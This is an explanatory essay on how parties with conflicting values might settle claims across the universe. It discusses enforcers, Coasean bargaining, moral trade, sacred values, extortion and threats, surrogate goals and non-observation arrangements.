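An enforcer strong enough to protect every region could also take them over. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An enforcer with that much power could change the borders between regions whenever it chose.

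A singleton could be a democracy, or an AI that people hardly notice in daily life. It needn't be a tyranny or make everyone alike. Bostrom adds that a moral code could also be a singleton if its followers treated each other better than outsiders, which would give everyone a reason to join. Such a code would need no central ruler, but people would still have to be able to tell who was following it, which brings back the problem of detection.

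Bostrom sees the main danger of a singleton as making our whole future depend on it. When one of many states goes bad, its people may emigrate, other states may invade or overtake it, and its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere. A singleton has no such outside checks, so a bad one might last forever with good enough surveillance and mind control. It might not need its subjects' cooperation. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

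In the three-party example, the exotic party gets 47 under a ban on suffering programs and 30 from fighting. Suppose there is a probability $r$ that the enforcer takes everything and leaves the exotic party with 0. The exotic party will sign only if $47(1-r)$ is greater than 30, so $r$ has to be below about 36%.

The objectors score −10 under the ban and −50 from fighting. If a takeover were as bad for them as a division with no minimum standard, at −70, they would sign as long as $r$ was below two thirds. But although the objectors most want an enforcer, they may also have the most to lose from a corrupt one, which could cause suffering in every region at once. If that outcome scored −1,000, they would sign only if $r$ was below about 4%.

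Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow code. Even with such guarantees, someone has to decide whether the code can change. Making it too hard to change may prevent moral progress, but if it is too easy, someone may rewrite it to serve their own ends. A vote of all regions could be no faster than the supercluster congress, and eventually some settlements would be too far away for the result to reach them.

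The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of contact with each other. No galaxy could then harm another, so parties with local values would no longer need the nightwatchmen. But Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after this point, and accepts that switching off the nightwatchmen would leave nothing to prevent suffering then. An objector who cares about suffering anywhere would want them to stay on.

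## Paying to settle an objection

Parties that can't agree on a universal rule, or don't trust anyone to enforce one, can still make separate deals. An objector might pay a neighbour to give up a practice, or the neighbour might pay the objector to tolerate it. Either payment is a buyout, and only the payer and the recipient have to agree to it.

### Trade between people with different morals

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help poor people and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they care about much more, and neither has to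 change the other's mind.

People who want opposite things can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so Rebecca and Christopher agree to give the money to Oxfam instead.

Only one side of the trade needs a moral motive. Victoria could pay strangers to become vegetarians, which Ord calls a mixed moral trade. Many buyouts in a divided universe would be like this, because the objector would get less of what it objects to and the owner would get more stars.

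A trade has to beat each party's baseline, which Ord calls the default. Sometimes no plan does this for both parties. Two friends might get far more done by working on one project together on a Sunday afternoon, but each thinks that joining the other's project is slightly worse than working alone on their own. They could toss a coin to choose the project, or one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity that the one who joins chooses. Ord thinks the donation would usually suit both of them better.

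### Why it may not matter who has the right

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argues that harms such as smoke and straying cattle are reciprocal. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, keeping the cattle out protects the farmer but harms the rancher, so the law has to allow one of them to harm the other.

In his example, two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three steers destroy $6 worth. If the rancher has to pay for damage, the third steer costs him an extra $3. If he doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The law affects who pays, but not how many cattle there are. FindLaw calls this outcome "efficient and invariant", if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

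Coase thought it was very unrealistic to assume that bargaining costs nothing. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the deal, whoever starts with the right keeps it. These costs could be enormous for parties in different galaxies.

Coase's farmer also has two advantages that an objector lacks. He can sell the crops he saves and pay the rancher from the proceeds, but someone who prevents suffering in a distant galaxy has nothing to sell and must pay from what they already own. The farmer can also fence out the cattle for $9 a year, so he will never pay the rancher more than that, whereas a fence doesn't help someone who objects to what happens on the other side of it.

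### A hundred owners and one objector

Suppose a hundred owners each gain 1 from some practice, and an objector values it at −3 for each owner who does it. The objector has 5 units of resources to spend. To isolate the effect of rights and wealth, assume bargaining is free and everyone keeps their word.

If the owners may act freely, each will stop for a payment of 1 or very slightly more. The objector runs out of resources after paying five of them. This reduces the harm from 300 to 285, so the objector gains 15 by spending 5, but the other 95 owners continue.

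Now suppose the objector holds a veto. An owner would have to pay 3 for permission, which is more than the practice is worth to any of them, so nobody pays and all hundred abstain.

So the same preferences lead to 95 owners doing it in one case and none in the other. Both outcomes are efficient in the sense that no further deal could benefit everyone involved. But the outcome is no longer invariant, because the objector can refuse payments of 300 in total but can't afford to pay 100.

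Once an objection is stronger than the owners' interest, its exact strength makes little difference, and the result depends mostly on the baseline and the objector's wealth. If the objector valued the practice at −3 million per owner, it could still pay only five owners to stop, and no owner could buy permission from it.

In Coase's example a court can decide who has the right, but the parties to a settlement may have no such court, so what each will accept depends on what it could win by other means. An objector with a one in four chance of winning a veto could expect about 29 owners to stop, since 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 5 = 28.75. It should refuse any deal that offers much less than that.

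The objector may also expect to become stronger. Tomasik compares this to valuing a start-up. He thinks the movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so it shouldn't settle early for too little. But waiting is risky. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value was lower than that.

### Paying for painless methods

Tomasik's proposal that suffering reducers trade stars and planets for painless algorithms looks much more promising than buying out a whole practice. Suppose each of the hundred owners gets 1 from running a program that suffers and would get 0.95 from a painless one. An owner would switch for a payment of 0.05, so the objector's budget of 5 is enough for all hundred.

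The objector would get the same result with a veto. Permission to use the painful program is worth only 0.05 to an owner, so every owner would switch without being paid. Coase's conclusion holds again, because the objector can now afford the change whoever has the right.

| Objection per owner | Objector's budget | Owner's cost of stopping | If owners may act freely | If the objector holds a veto |
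|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 1 | 5 stop | All 100 abstain |
| −3 | 100 | 1 | All 100 stop | All 100 abstain |
| −0.5 | 5 | 1 | Nobody stops | All 100 buy permission |
| −3 | 5 | 0.05 | All 100 switch | All 100 switch |

An objector with a small budget may therefore do best to spend it on research. If it could find a painless program that was just as good as the painful one, the owners would have no reason to refuse to switch, and the objector could keep its stars.

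The owners could still charge more than 0.05. Preventing the suffering in one region is worth 3 to the objector, so any price between 0.05 and 3 could leave both sides better off. Coase likewise says that the exact payment depends on how shrewdly the two sides bargain. If each owner held out for 0.5, the objector could afford to pay only ten of them.

Ord warns that a moral trade can make things worse in the eyes of people outside it. A suffering reducer might trade planets to someone who dismantles them, which would upset a conservationist who had no part in the deal. Ord thinks that if people of all views traded, outsiders would probably gain more than they lost overall, since many trades would please them too, but that would not help this conservationist.

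### Objectors who are hard to repay

In the cases so far, 3 units of resources would make up for one owner's practice in the objector's view. For a strict negative utilitarian, no amount of resources makes up for suffering in itself, but it may accept resources in exchange for allowing the practice in one place, in order to prevent suffering in others.

Suppose such a party holds a veto over one owner who values the practice at 5, while ten other owners may act freely and value it at 1 each. The first owner pays the objector 4 for permission, and the objector uses the money to pay four of the others to stop. The number of regions with suffering falls from ten to seven. But if every owner had already stopped, the payment could not prevent any suffering, so the objector would refuse any offer.

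A lexical negative utilitarian might accept the same deal, since it also leaves less suffering overall. Other objectors would refuse because they think it wrong to authorise torture in one region to prevent it in four others. Ord notes that people who believe in strict moral limits can't accept a trade that requires them to cross one. They can usually pay someone else to stop doing wrong, however, so paying an owner to abstain is much easier for them than accepting money to tolerate what the owner does.

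An absolute objector might accept payment, but only for the whole practice at once. Suppose a hundred owners would each gain 1 from the practice, and the objector would lose 80 whether one owner or all of them went ahead, but could be repaid in resources. If the objector holds a veto, no single owner can afford permission, but together they can pay 0.8 each and all go ahead. If the loss were 300, their combined gain of 100 would not be enough. No payment would satisfy an objector who thinks nothing could make up for a single case.

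The absolute objector is also in a weak position as a buyer. With a budget of 5, it gains nothing by stopping five owners, so it keeps its money and all hundred go ahead. Even with a budget of 200 and a loss of 300 to avoid, it could pay 99 owners 1 each to stop, only for the last to demand most of the remaining 101, because the earlier payments are wasted unless he stops too. An additive objector could refuse and lose only 3. The absolute objector could protect itself by making every payment conditional on all hundred agreeing, but any owner could still hold out for more.

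Extra objectors don't necessarily make a buyout easier. If three parties each value an owner's practice at −3, each would gain 2 by paying him 1 to stop, but 3 if someone else paid, so each may wait for the others. If each holds a veto, the owner has to compensate all three, so permission costs him 9 rather than the 3 he would pay a single objector.

### Whether the payment changes anything

Victoria can ask Paul whether he has eaten meat this year, but she will find it harder to know whether he would have become a vegetarian without the deal. He may not know himself. Ord calls confidence about this "counterfactual trust". The question rarely arises when someone buys from a greengrocer, because nobody thinks he would otherwise have given his vegetables away for free.

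Suppose only 40 of the hundred owners intend to use the practice, and the objector can't tell which. If it pays five owners at random, it stops an average of two from using the practice. Each payment of 1 prevents an expected harm of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the deal is still barely worth making. It would not be if fewer than a third of the owners intended to use the practice.

Letting the owners compete on price makes this worse. The 60 who never wanted the practice lose nothing by promising to avoid it, so they will accept almost any payment. An objector who takes the cheapest offers could spend its whole budget without preventing anything. Some owners might take up the practice hoping someone will pay them to stop.

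Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest when a deal lasts no more than about a year and the parties know each other's characters. A settlement might last billions of years, and nobody can say what an owner would otherwise have done over that time. An objector could reduce the uncertainty by paying owners to replace programs they already run at a profit. But this would prevent less harm than acting before the programs spread.

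The parties also have to trust each other to keep the deal. Ord suggests that they could check on each other from time to time and end the arrangement if one side cheats. They could also each leave a deposit that they forfeit by breaking their promise. He points out that consequentialists may be especially hard to trust. If nobody can enforce the deal and cheating won't hurt their reputation, most forms of consequentialism require them to break it whenever that has better results. A total utilitarian who had accepted stars in return for using painless programs might go back to the painful ones as soon as nobody could find out.

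### Whether people accept deals about their moral beliefs

A deal that in theory benefits both sides may still offend them. Pelc tested this in two American surveys, using trades like Rebecca and Christopher's. Respondents imagined that they and an opponent would each give $100 to a charity or a public park programme instead of to their own side.

In the first survey, of 2,244 people, 86% accepted such a deal between Democrats and Republicans, and 73% accepted one between opponents on abortion. The second survey, of 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 83% still accepted. The rate was 78% among strong partisans and 88% among moderates.

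Pelc also asked people in the first survey for their main reservation. In the partisan version, the most common was that the other person might not keep the deal (305 of 1,122 people). Pelc concludes that practical worries outweigh moral ones. That is less clear in the abortion version, where 256 people chose distrust but 329 chose one of two moral reservations, either that people shouldn't make deals about moral beliefs or that they would be betraying their own.

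People were less willing to accept the deals when told how members of Congress trade votes, although Pelc had expected the comparison to make the deals seem normal. The effect was stronger among people who judge actions by duties rather than results.

These surveys involved imaginary money, and the trades required very little of either side. Each gave up a donation that the other would have cancelled out, and nobody had to tolerate something they thought was evil. There is little real experience with such trades. The website Repledge planned to match opposing political donations before the 2012 presidential election and send the money to charity, but it never made a trade. Ord suspects that unresolved legal questions stopped it, while Pelc blames a lack of funds.

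### Experiments on sacred values

Psychologists call a value sacred when people consider it so important that they refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied how people react when someone puts a price on a sacred value.

For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from political groups on campus. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and sales that American law forbids or restricts, including sales of votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. Libertarians were hardly bothered by either, but the main comparison included only 12 of them.

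In their second experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy. In one version, Johnny's liver transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the other, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy. The researchers also varied whether the director decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny.

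People thought better of a director who took his time choosing between two boys, but worse of one who took his time choosing between Johnny and money. Even a director who saved Johnny provoked more outrage if he decided after long thought (3.43) than if he decided quickly (1.51). An owner who spent years considering what to charge for ending torture might get a similar reaction, even if he eventually ended it for free.

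These participants were judging a stranger's decision, but Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked people about compromises in a conflict they were living through. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

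All the participants opposed the compromises. Some also rejected any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people, and the researchers called them moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students, and around 80% of the refugees. The absolutist settlers refused to give up any of the Land of Israel.

Each participant considered one of three versions of a peace deal, which the researchers assigned at random. One of the two sets of deals that they wrote for settlers went as follows:

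| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Compromise only | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a material benefit | The same, and the United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

The material benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. But it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. In some versions the benefit was money, and in others it was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the other side's violence.

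Symbolic concessions softened the absolutists' reactions. The researchers chose concessions that would add little practical value. In the settlers' case, Israel was not going to absorb any refugees anyway. Among absolutist students, a symbolic concession by Israel cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half. Among absolutist settlers, a symbolic concession by the Palestinians cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by about three quarters. The evidence that it lowered settlers' average support for violence was weaker.

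Ginges and colleagues also quote leaders who wanted gestures of this kind. Ghazi Hamad of Hamas said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for the tragedy of 1948, and then they could talk about negotiating over the right of return. A retired Israeli general said Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

The anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, has since summarized similar work in other countries (Library of Social Science, 2018). He reports that offers of money or safety can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

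These results are a good reason not to assume that a bigger payment always makes a deal more likely. They show only that absolutists would oppose the deal less fiercely if it included a symbolic concession, not that they would accept it. The deals were also hypothetical, and people had nothing to lose by refusing. Tetlock and colleagues caution that people's choices may not match what they proclaim about their sacred values. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) later reports that people often go along with such trades once someone describes them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

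Drawing conclusions about parties in the far future is even harder. They may have thought about their values for centuries, or altered their own minds so that offers of money no longer make them angry. They might all react like Tetlock's libertarians. We can't infer from the experiments how many future parties will hold sacred values, but any that resemble present-day people in this respect could take a generous offer as an insult.

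This should matter least for suffering algorithms, where the owner cares only about the program's output and the objector is eager to pay. It could matter a lot if the objector offered planets to nature lovers who consider wilderness sacred, or to a faith that considers eternal punishment just. Tomasik suggests that such people may trade one sacred value for another, so the parties would need more than one form of payment.

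The form of the payment may also matter. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026), in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, find that public support for controversial payments depends partly on whether institutions separate compensation from decisions about who gets what. A settlement might do this by having a common fund compensate every region that adopts painless methods, so that no objector has to offer a price to a particular owner.

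Symbolic concessions would help more with some objections than with others. If believers mind mainly that their neighbours show contempt for their god, a sincere apology might give them much of what they want. A suffering reducer might be less angry if nature lovers acknowledged that predators cause terrible pain, but the acknowledgement wouldn't reduce the number of animals eaten alive.

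## Threats and manufactured objections

In the buyouts discussed so far, the owner had some use for the practice that the objector wanted to stop. But an objector who will pay to prevent suffering in a distant galaxy may pay even if no one there had a reason to cause it. Anyone who holds a region can therefore offer, in return for payment, not to do what the objector most dislikes there.

Parties with purely local values don't have this problem. A neighbour can threaten them only with an attack, and strong defences help against that. Defences don't protect a universe-wide value, because the harm happens in someone else's region, where the settlement may allow it.

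The more a party cares about what others do, the more vulnerable it is to extortion. An owner with a real use for a practice will give it up for slightly more than it is worth to him. Someone who would cause suffering only to get paid gives up nothing by refraining, so the price depends mainly on how much the objector would pay. A party that cares twice as much about animals would pay up to twice as much to protect them, if it had the resources. Even the owner of a single planet could extort a party whose objection is absolute.

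### Telling a threat from a trade

In an example from William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals being mistreated and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he thinks are worthless. In an honest trade, both sides agree that the arrangements behind the deal leave the world no worse. Here, Bob may well think Alice's threat has made the world worse, whether or not he gives in.

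Suppose the mistreatment would be worth −3 to Bob, and Alice asks for 2 to refrain. The table gives the results for Bob.

| | Alice wants the practice for its own sake | Alice would do it only to put pressure on Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no proposal | −3 | 0 |
| Bob pays | −2 | −2 |
| Bob refuses and Alice goes ahead | −3 | −3 |

Alice makes the same proposal in both columns, and Bob does better by paying in both. The columns differ only in the first row, the baseline, which Bob can't observe once Alice has made her proposal.

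MacAskill and Moorhouse add that Bob would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed. That preference can't serve as a test, though, because if Alice were a nature lover who sincerely wanted real predators, Bob might gain by paying her to keep fewer of them and still wish she had never existed. A better comparison is with an Alice who has the same wants but can't bargain with Bob.

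Philosophers have the same difficulty with coercion in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ordinary offer has the same structure as a threat, and most theorists distinguish the two by comparing them to a baseline. For example, "your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but could be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

Nozick showed that baselines can conflict. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick would use whichever baseline the slave prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

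None of these baselines works well between regions. If the baseline is what usually happens, Alice can turn her threat into an offer by mistreating animals for long enough beforehand. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights. But a settlement without a universal floor gives Alice the right to do as she likes at home, so under that settlement her proposal to Bob counts as an offer.

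Another philosopher, Michael Gorr, lets the recipient's preferences set the baseline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones severely disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change it for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones. By that standard, an owner who offers to give up any practice if an objector pays is an extortionist.

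Even when the parties agree on a baseline, the facts may be unclear. A blog post, *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), describes a neighbour who asks for payment in return for not adding a second storey that would block your view of the ocean. If she really wants the extra storey but values it less than you value the view, the payment benefits you both. If she proposed it only to be paid off, she is extorting you, but the building plans you see would be the same.

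Motives can also be mixed. Alice might keep ten animals in bad conditions because she enjoys it, and another thousand because Bob pays her for each one she releases. Or she might have a legitimate deal with Bob and demand more when it comes up for renewal. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describes a similar case, in which a merchant raises his prices. This leaves his customers worse off, but it is a less generous offer rather than a threat.

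### What a small share of carried-out threats could cost

If Bob always gave in, he would lose resources, but the threats would harm no animals. But some threats will probably fail, since Alice may wrongly expect Bob to give in while he wrongly thinks she is bluffing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what this could cost, in a footnote to the Forethought essay. Suppose a fraction $t$ of all resources goes into carrying out threats, in the worst way possible by the lights of some moral view, and the rest does as much good as possible. If a unit of resources can do 1 unit of good or $w$ units of harm, the value of the future is

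$$(1-t) - wt = 1 - (1+w)t.$$

With 1% of resources going into carried-out threats, the results are:

| Harm from one unit of resources, compared with the good it could do ($w$) | Value of the future, if 1 is the best possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 49 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.01 |

If 99% of the universe is put to the best possible use and 1% to the worst, a classical utilitarian who thinks the worst use is as bad as the best is good would lose only 2% of the value of a perfect universe. Someone who gives bads 100 times as much weight as goods would prefer an empty universe to this one.

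The weight $w$ depends on the worst thing anyone could do, whereas the cross-region weight $k$ depended on what a neighbour wanted to do for its own reasons. So $w$ may be large even for a party with harmless neighbours. It could be large because the party cares more about suffering than happiness, or because intense suffering turns out to take far fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it.

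Views on which value has an upper limit can differ on how much carried-out threats matter. Take a view on which one galaxy full of good lives is as good as the universe can get, and bads and goods have equal weight. Suppose that 1% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, or 200 million, contain the results of carried-out threats, and the others are full of good lives.

If the view adds goods and bads together before applying the limit, the surplus is 19.6 billion galaxies' worth of good, so the future still has the maximum value. If it applies the limit to goods separately, all the good counts for 1 and the bads count for −200 million. If the bads have a matching limit, the two cancel out and the future has zero value.

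MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the following verdicts in Forethought's essay. A "mostly-great" future is one that achieves most of the value it could have.

| Moral view | With a small but meaningful share of carried-out threats | With no such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted together, bads not much heavier | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads much heavier | Unlikely | More hopeful |
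| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and the total may be negative | More hopeful |
| No upper limit, bads not much heavier | Uncertain | Still uncertain, because such views compete for resources |
| No upper limit, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Still uncertain, for the same reason |

The 1% is an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that other researchers are reluctant to publish on them because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. But since MacAskill and Moorhouse are very unsure which moral view is correct, and most of the views they consider are sensitive to threats, they think preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it uses many resources.

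Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

### Exaggerated, invented and adopted objections

So far Bob's objection has been real. But a settlement that pays objectors, or gives them vetoes, also gives parties a reason to object.

In the three-party example, the objectors score −10 under a ban on suffering programs and −50 from fighting, so they would sign. But they could pretend that wild animals' pain troubles them so much that they would rather fight than accept it. If the nature lovers believed this, they would agree to keep only 40% of their wild planets, giving up nearly everything they stood to gain from the settlement. The objectors would then score 2. If the nature lovers refused and the talks collapsed, the objectors would score −50.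 They would be risking 40 to gain 12, so bluffing raises their expected score only if it works more than about 77% of the time.

Bluffs like this also hurt people whose objections really are absolute. Once the other parties expect exaggeration, they may offer these people a compromise they can't accept.

Vetoes reward parties for inventing objections. If the hundred owners each gain 1 from some practice, a party that holds a veto but doesn't mind the practice could claim to be hurt by 0.5 per owner and sell permission to all of them for 50. If three parties do this, each owner has to pay 1.5 for something worth 1, so they all give up the practice. The owners lose 100 in total, and no one benefits.

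If the parties could read each other's minds, they could detect an objection that a group had made up, but not one that the group had changed itself to hold. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, MacAskill warns that groups might alter themselves, or make binding commitments, to produce things that others regard as bad unless they are paid. A group that could alter itself in this way could also make itself sincerely hate whatever its neighbours most enjoy.

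However, an agent that adopts an objection really does become worse off when its neighbours go ahead with what it objects to, so they can now threaten it with something it didn't mind before.

Owners have the opposite temptation, to start doing things others object to in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat to get such a payment. He compares this to the way insurance makes people careless about risks. He doubts that this behavior would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse.

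This would protect buyers, but it would prevent honest deals as well as sham ones. It also wouldn't prevent threats, since Alice can threaten Bob without waiting for him to make an offer.

In Coase's examples, the law's choice of who holds the right affected who paid, but here it also affects who has a reason to lie. Owners who are free to act gain by pretending to want a practice, and objectors with a veto gain by pretending to mind it.

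### Refusing to pay

Bob could adopt a policy of never giving in. If Alice believes him, she has nothing to gain by threatening to do something that would leave her worse off.

Refusing to give in works best when each threatened harm is fairly small. Suppose Bob loses 2 units each time he gives in, and doing so would lead to 100 threats, for a total loss of 200. If refusing prevents all but one of those threats, and Alice carries that one out, he loses only 3. But if the threat she carried out did 300 units of harm instead, he would lose more by refusing than by giving in to all 100.

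In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Baumann also warns that firmly committing to not giving in can invite punishment. Such a commitment makes threats less effective, so people who use threats have a reason to punish the party that made it and discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would fall on whatever that party cares about most. Baumann still thinks such commitments may prove valuable.

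Bob would also have to tell threats from trades. If he refused every proposal to compensate someone for not causing suffering, he would lose Tomasik's deal for painless algorithms, which could prevent far more harm than the threats could cause.

### Banning threats by law

Most legal systems already punish blackmail and extortion, and many won't enforce a contract signed under duress. But Forethought points out that existing law doesn't rule out all value-destroying threats, which suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. The law also protects people much less against threats to withhold some great good. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry less about those, because a threat to cause harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources.

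The legal scholar Mitchell Berman defends the theory that a threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. This theory would give Bob little protection if the settlement allows Alice to mistreat animals at home. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that the theory is inadequate because someone who falsely threatens to harm you does a different and probably worse wrong than someone who falsely warns you of a danger from elsewhere. If Anderson is right, the parties could consistently allow Alice to do something but forbid her to threaten it.

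A court would still have to work out why Alice was doing it. A universal floor avoids that question by banning the act whatever the motive. People would give up little if the floor banned acts that nobody wants for their own sake, such as torture for no purpose, and these may also be the acts that threaten Bob most. A floor would not work for wild predators, because the nature lovers sincerely want them.

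MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't convinced that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides. Parties with local values might object because they would pay for enforcement and gain little. Those who expect to profit from threats might object unless they were compensated for giving them up, which would reward them for being dangerous.

### Fixing the baseline in advance

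The parties could instead agree on a date and recognise only the practices and objections that existed then, much as the Peace of Westphalia used 1 January 1624 as its reference date. Alice would gain nothing by starting to mistreat animals afterwards, and nobody could claim compensation for an objection they formed later.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which each side spends resources on weapons to improve its position if talks fail. Constantinos Syropoulos and his co-authors find that when the sides are alike, they all do best under the bargaining rule that gives the least weight to what would happen without a deal.

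For example, suppose two parties have 100 units to divide, and each would get nothing without a deal, so they split them evenly. Now let either party spend 10 of the units on weapons that would guarantee it 30 if talks failed. If only one arms, 90 units remain. The armed party gets its 30 plus half of the other 60, for a total of 60, and the unarmed party gets 30. If both arm, they divide 80 units and get 40 each. Each party does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a rule that always split the resources evenly.

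A party that is already much stronger has no reason to accept a rule that counts only the practices and objections that exist by a cut-off date. The date also has to come as a surprise, because parties who know about it a year ahead can use that year to acquire practices and objections. And a strict cut-off would ignore people who sincerely object later because they discover that some common computer program suffers.

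### Surrogate goals

The proposals so far try to prevent threats, while a surrogate goal is meant to make threats harmless if they are carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann later coined the term.

Baumann's example is a woman who fears death threats. She makes herself care even more about preventing something meaningless, such as the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Extortionists now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if they carry out the threat, they make a platinum sphere instead of killing her.

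In the example with $w = 100$, carried-out threats turned an otherwise perfect future into one worth −0.01. If all the threats had targeted surrogate goals, the same 1% of resources would have gone into platinum, and the future would have kept 99% of its value by the original standard.

This is hard to do. The surrogate goal has to be rare enough not to interfere with ordinary life, and unrelated enough to the real goal that one act can't harm both. Other people have to believe the change is real. Threatening the surrogate should also be about as attractive as threatening the real goal, because people may punish her for making the change if it is less attractive, and she will face more threats if it is more attractive.

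*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines a trade-off that arises when each side knows things the other doesn't. A party can't make its loss of bargaining power as small as it likes and still be confident that the other side will threaten the surrogate goal instead of the original one. If the original threat is bad enough, the loss may be worth accepting.

Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that the new values would be unstable. A person who had made herself dread platinum spheres would have a reason to change her values again, either by adopting some other goal in the same way or by getting rid of the dread. Baumann thinks the person could avoid this by also caring about keeping her new values.

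Universe-wide values complicate the use of surrogate goals. Most parties want to prevent torture, so a threat of torture puts pressure on all of them at once. If each party adopts a different surrogate, a threat against one surrogate affects only one party, and torture remains the more effective threat. The parties could all adopt the same surrogate, but Baumann notes that each might do better by choosing a different one.

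Researchers have since generalised the idea to "safe Pareto improvements". *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines these as changes to everyone's strategies that necessarily leave all of them better off. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* notes that the parties don't have to agree on what deal would be fair, which is useful when they disagree about most other things.

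Baumann thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for advanced AI systems than for people, who can't easily give themselves new goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies the method in language-model agents, using the goal of preventing money from being burned as an example.

Baumann tentatively suggests that humans may already have something like a surrogate goal, because they become furious when someone burns a flag or a holy book, even though this does no direct damage to the country or the faith. But people who see their holy book burned are distressed. A surrogate goal attracts threats only if its holder cares about it, so carrying out a threat against it may still hurt someone.

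## Arrangements in which parties cannot observe each other

A threat can work only if its target learns of it. If Alice couldn't contact Bob, she would gain nothing by offering to spare her animals for a fee. The parties could therefore choose a non-observation arrangement, a settlement in which they can't learn what happens in each other's regions. Objectors also wouldn't have to see what they object to, and some might hope that would be enough.

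### Three ways to keep regions apart

*Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that stop information from the outer regions reaching the inner ones, for three reasons. People near Earth want recognisably human lives, and news from stranger regions would turn their world into science fiction. They might also find their ordinary concerns trivial if they knew about galaxy-scale projects. And outsiders could change their values by offering trades, making arguments or simply broadcasting their existence.

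This arrangement blocks information in only one direction. The mundane party's descendants would never hear about "shrimp on heroin", but a suffering reducer in a distant galaxy could look back and see wild animals dying near Earth.

Agreed silence works in both directions. The parties promise not to send messages and not to look. This needs very little machinery, but one curious person with a telescope can break the agreement. (The telescope might not reveal much, because it can't show what a distant computer is running.)

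The expansion of space will eventually separate groups of galaxies permanently. This separation needs no enforcement, and no one can cancel it. But neighbouring groups will be able to communicate for billions of years before then, and galaxies held together by gravity will always remain within reach of each other.

Someone has to maintain a firewall, and that enforcer may need to know what is on the other side. The enforcer could inspect every region without telling the residents what it finds, so a settlement could have both a firewall and a universal floor.

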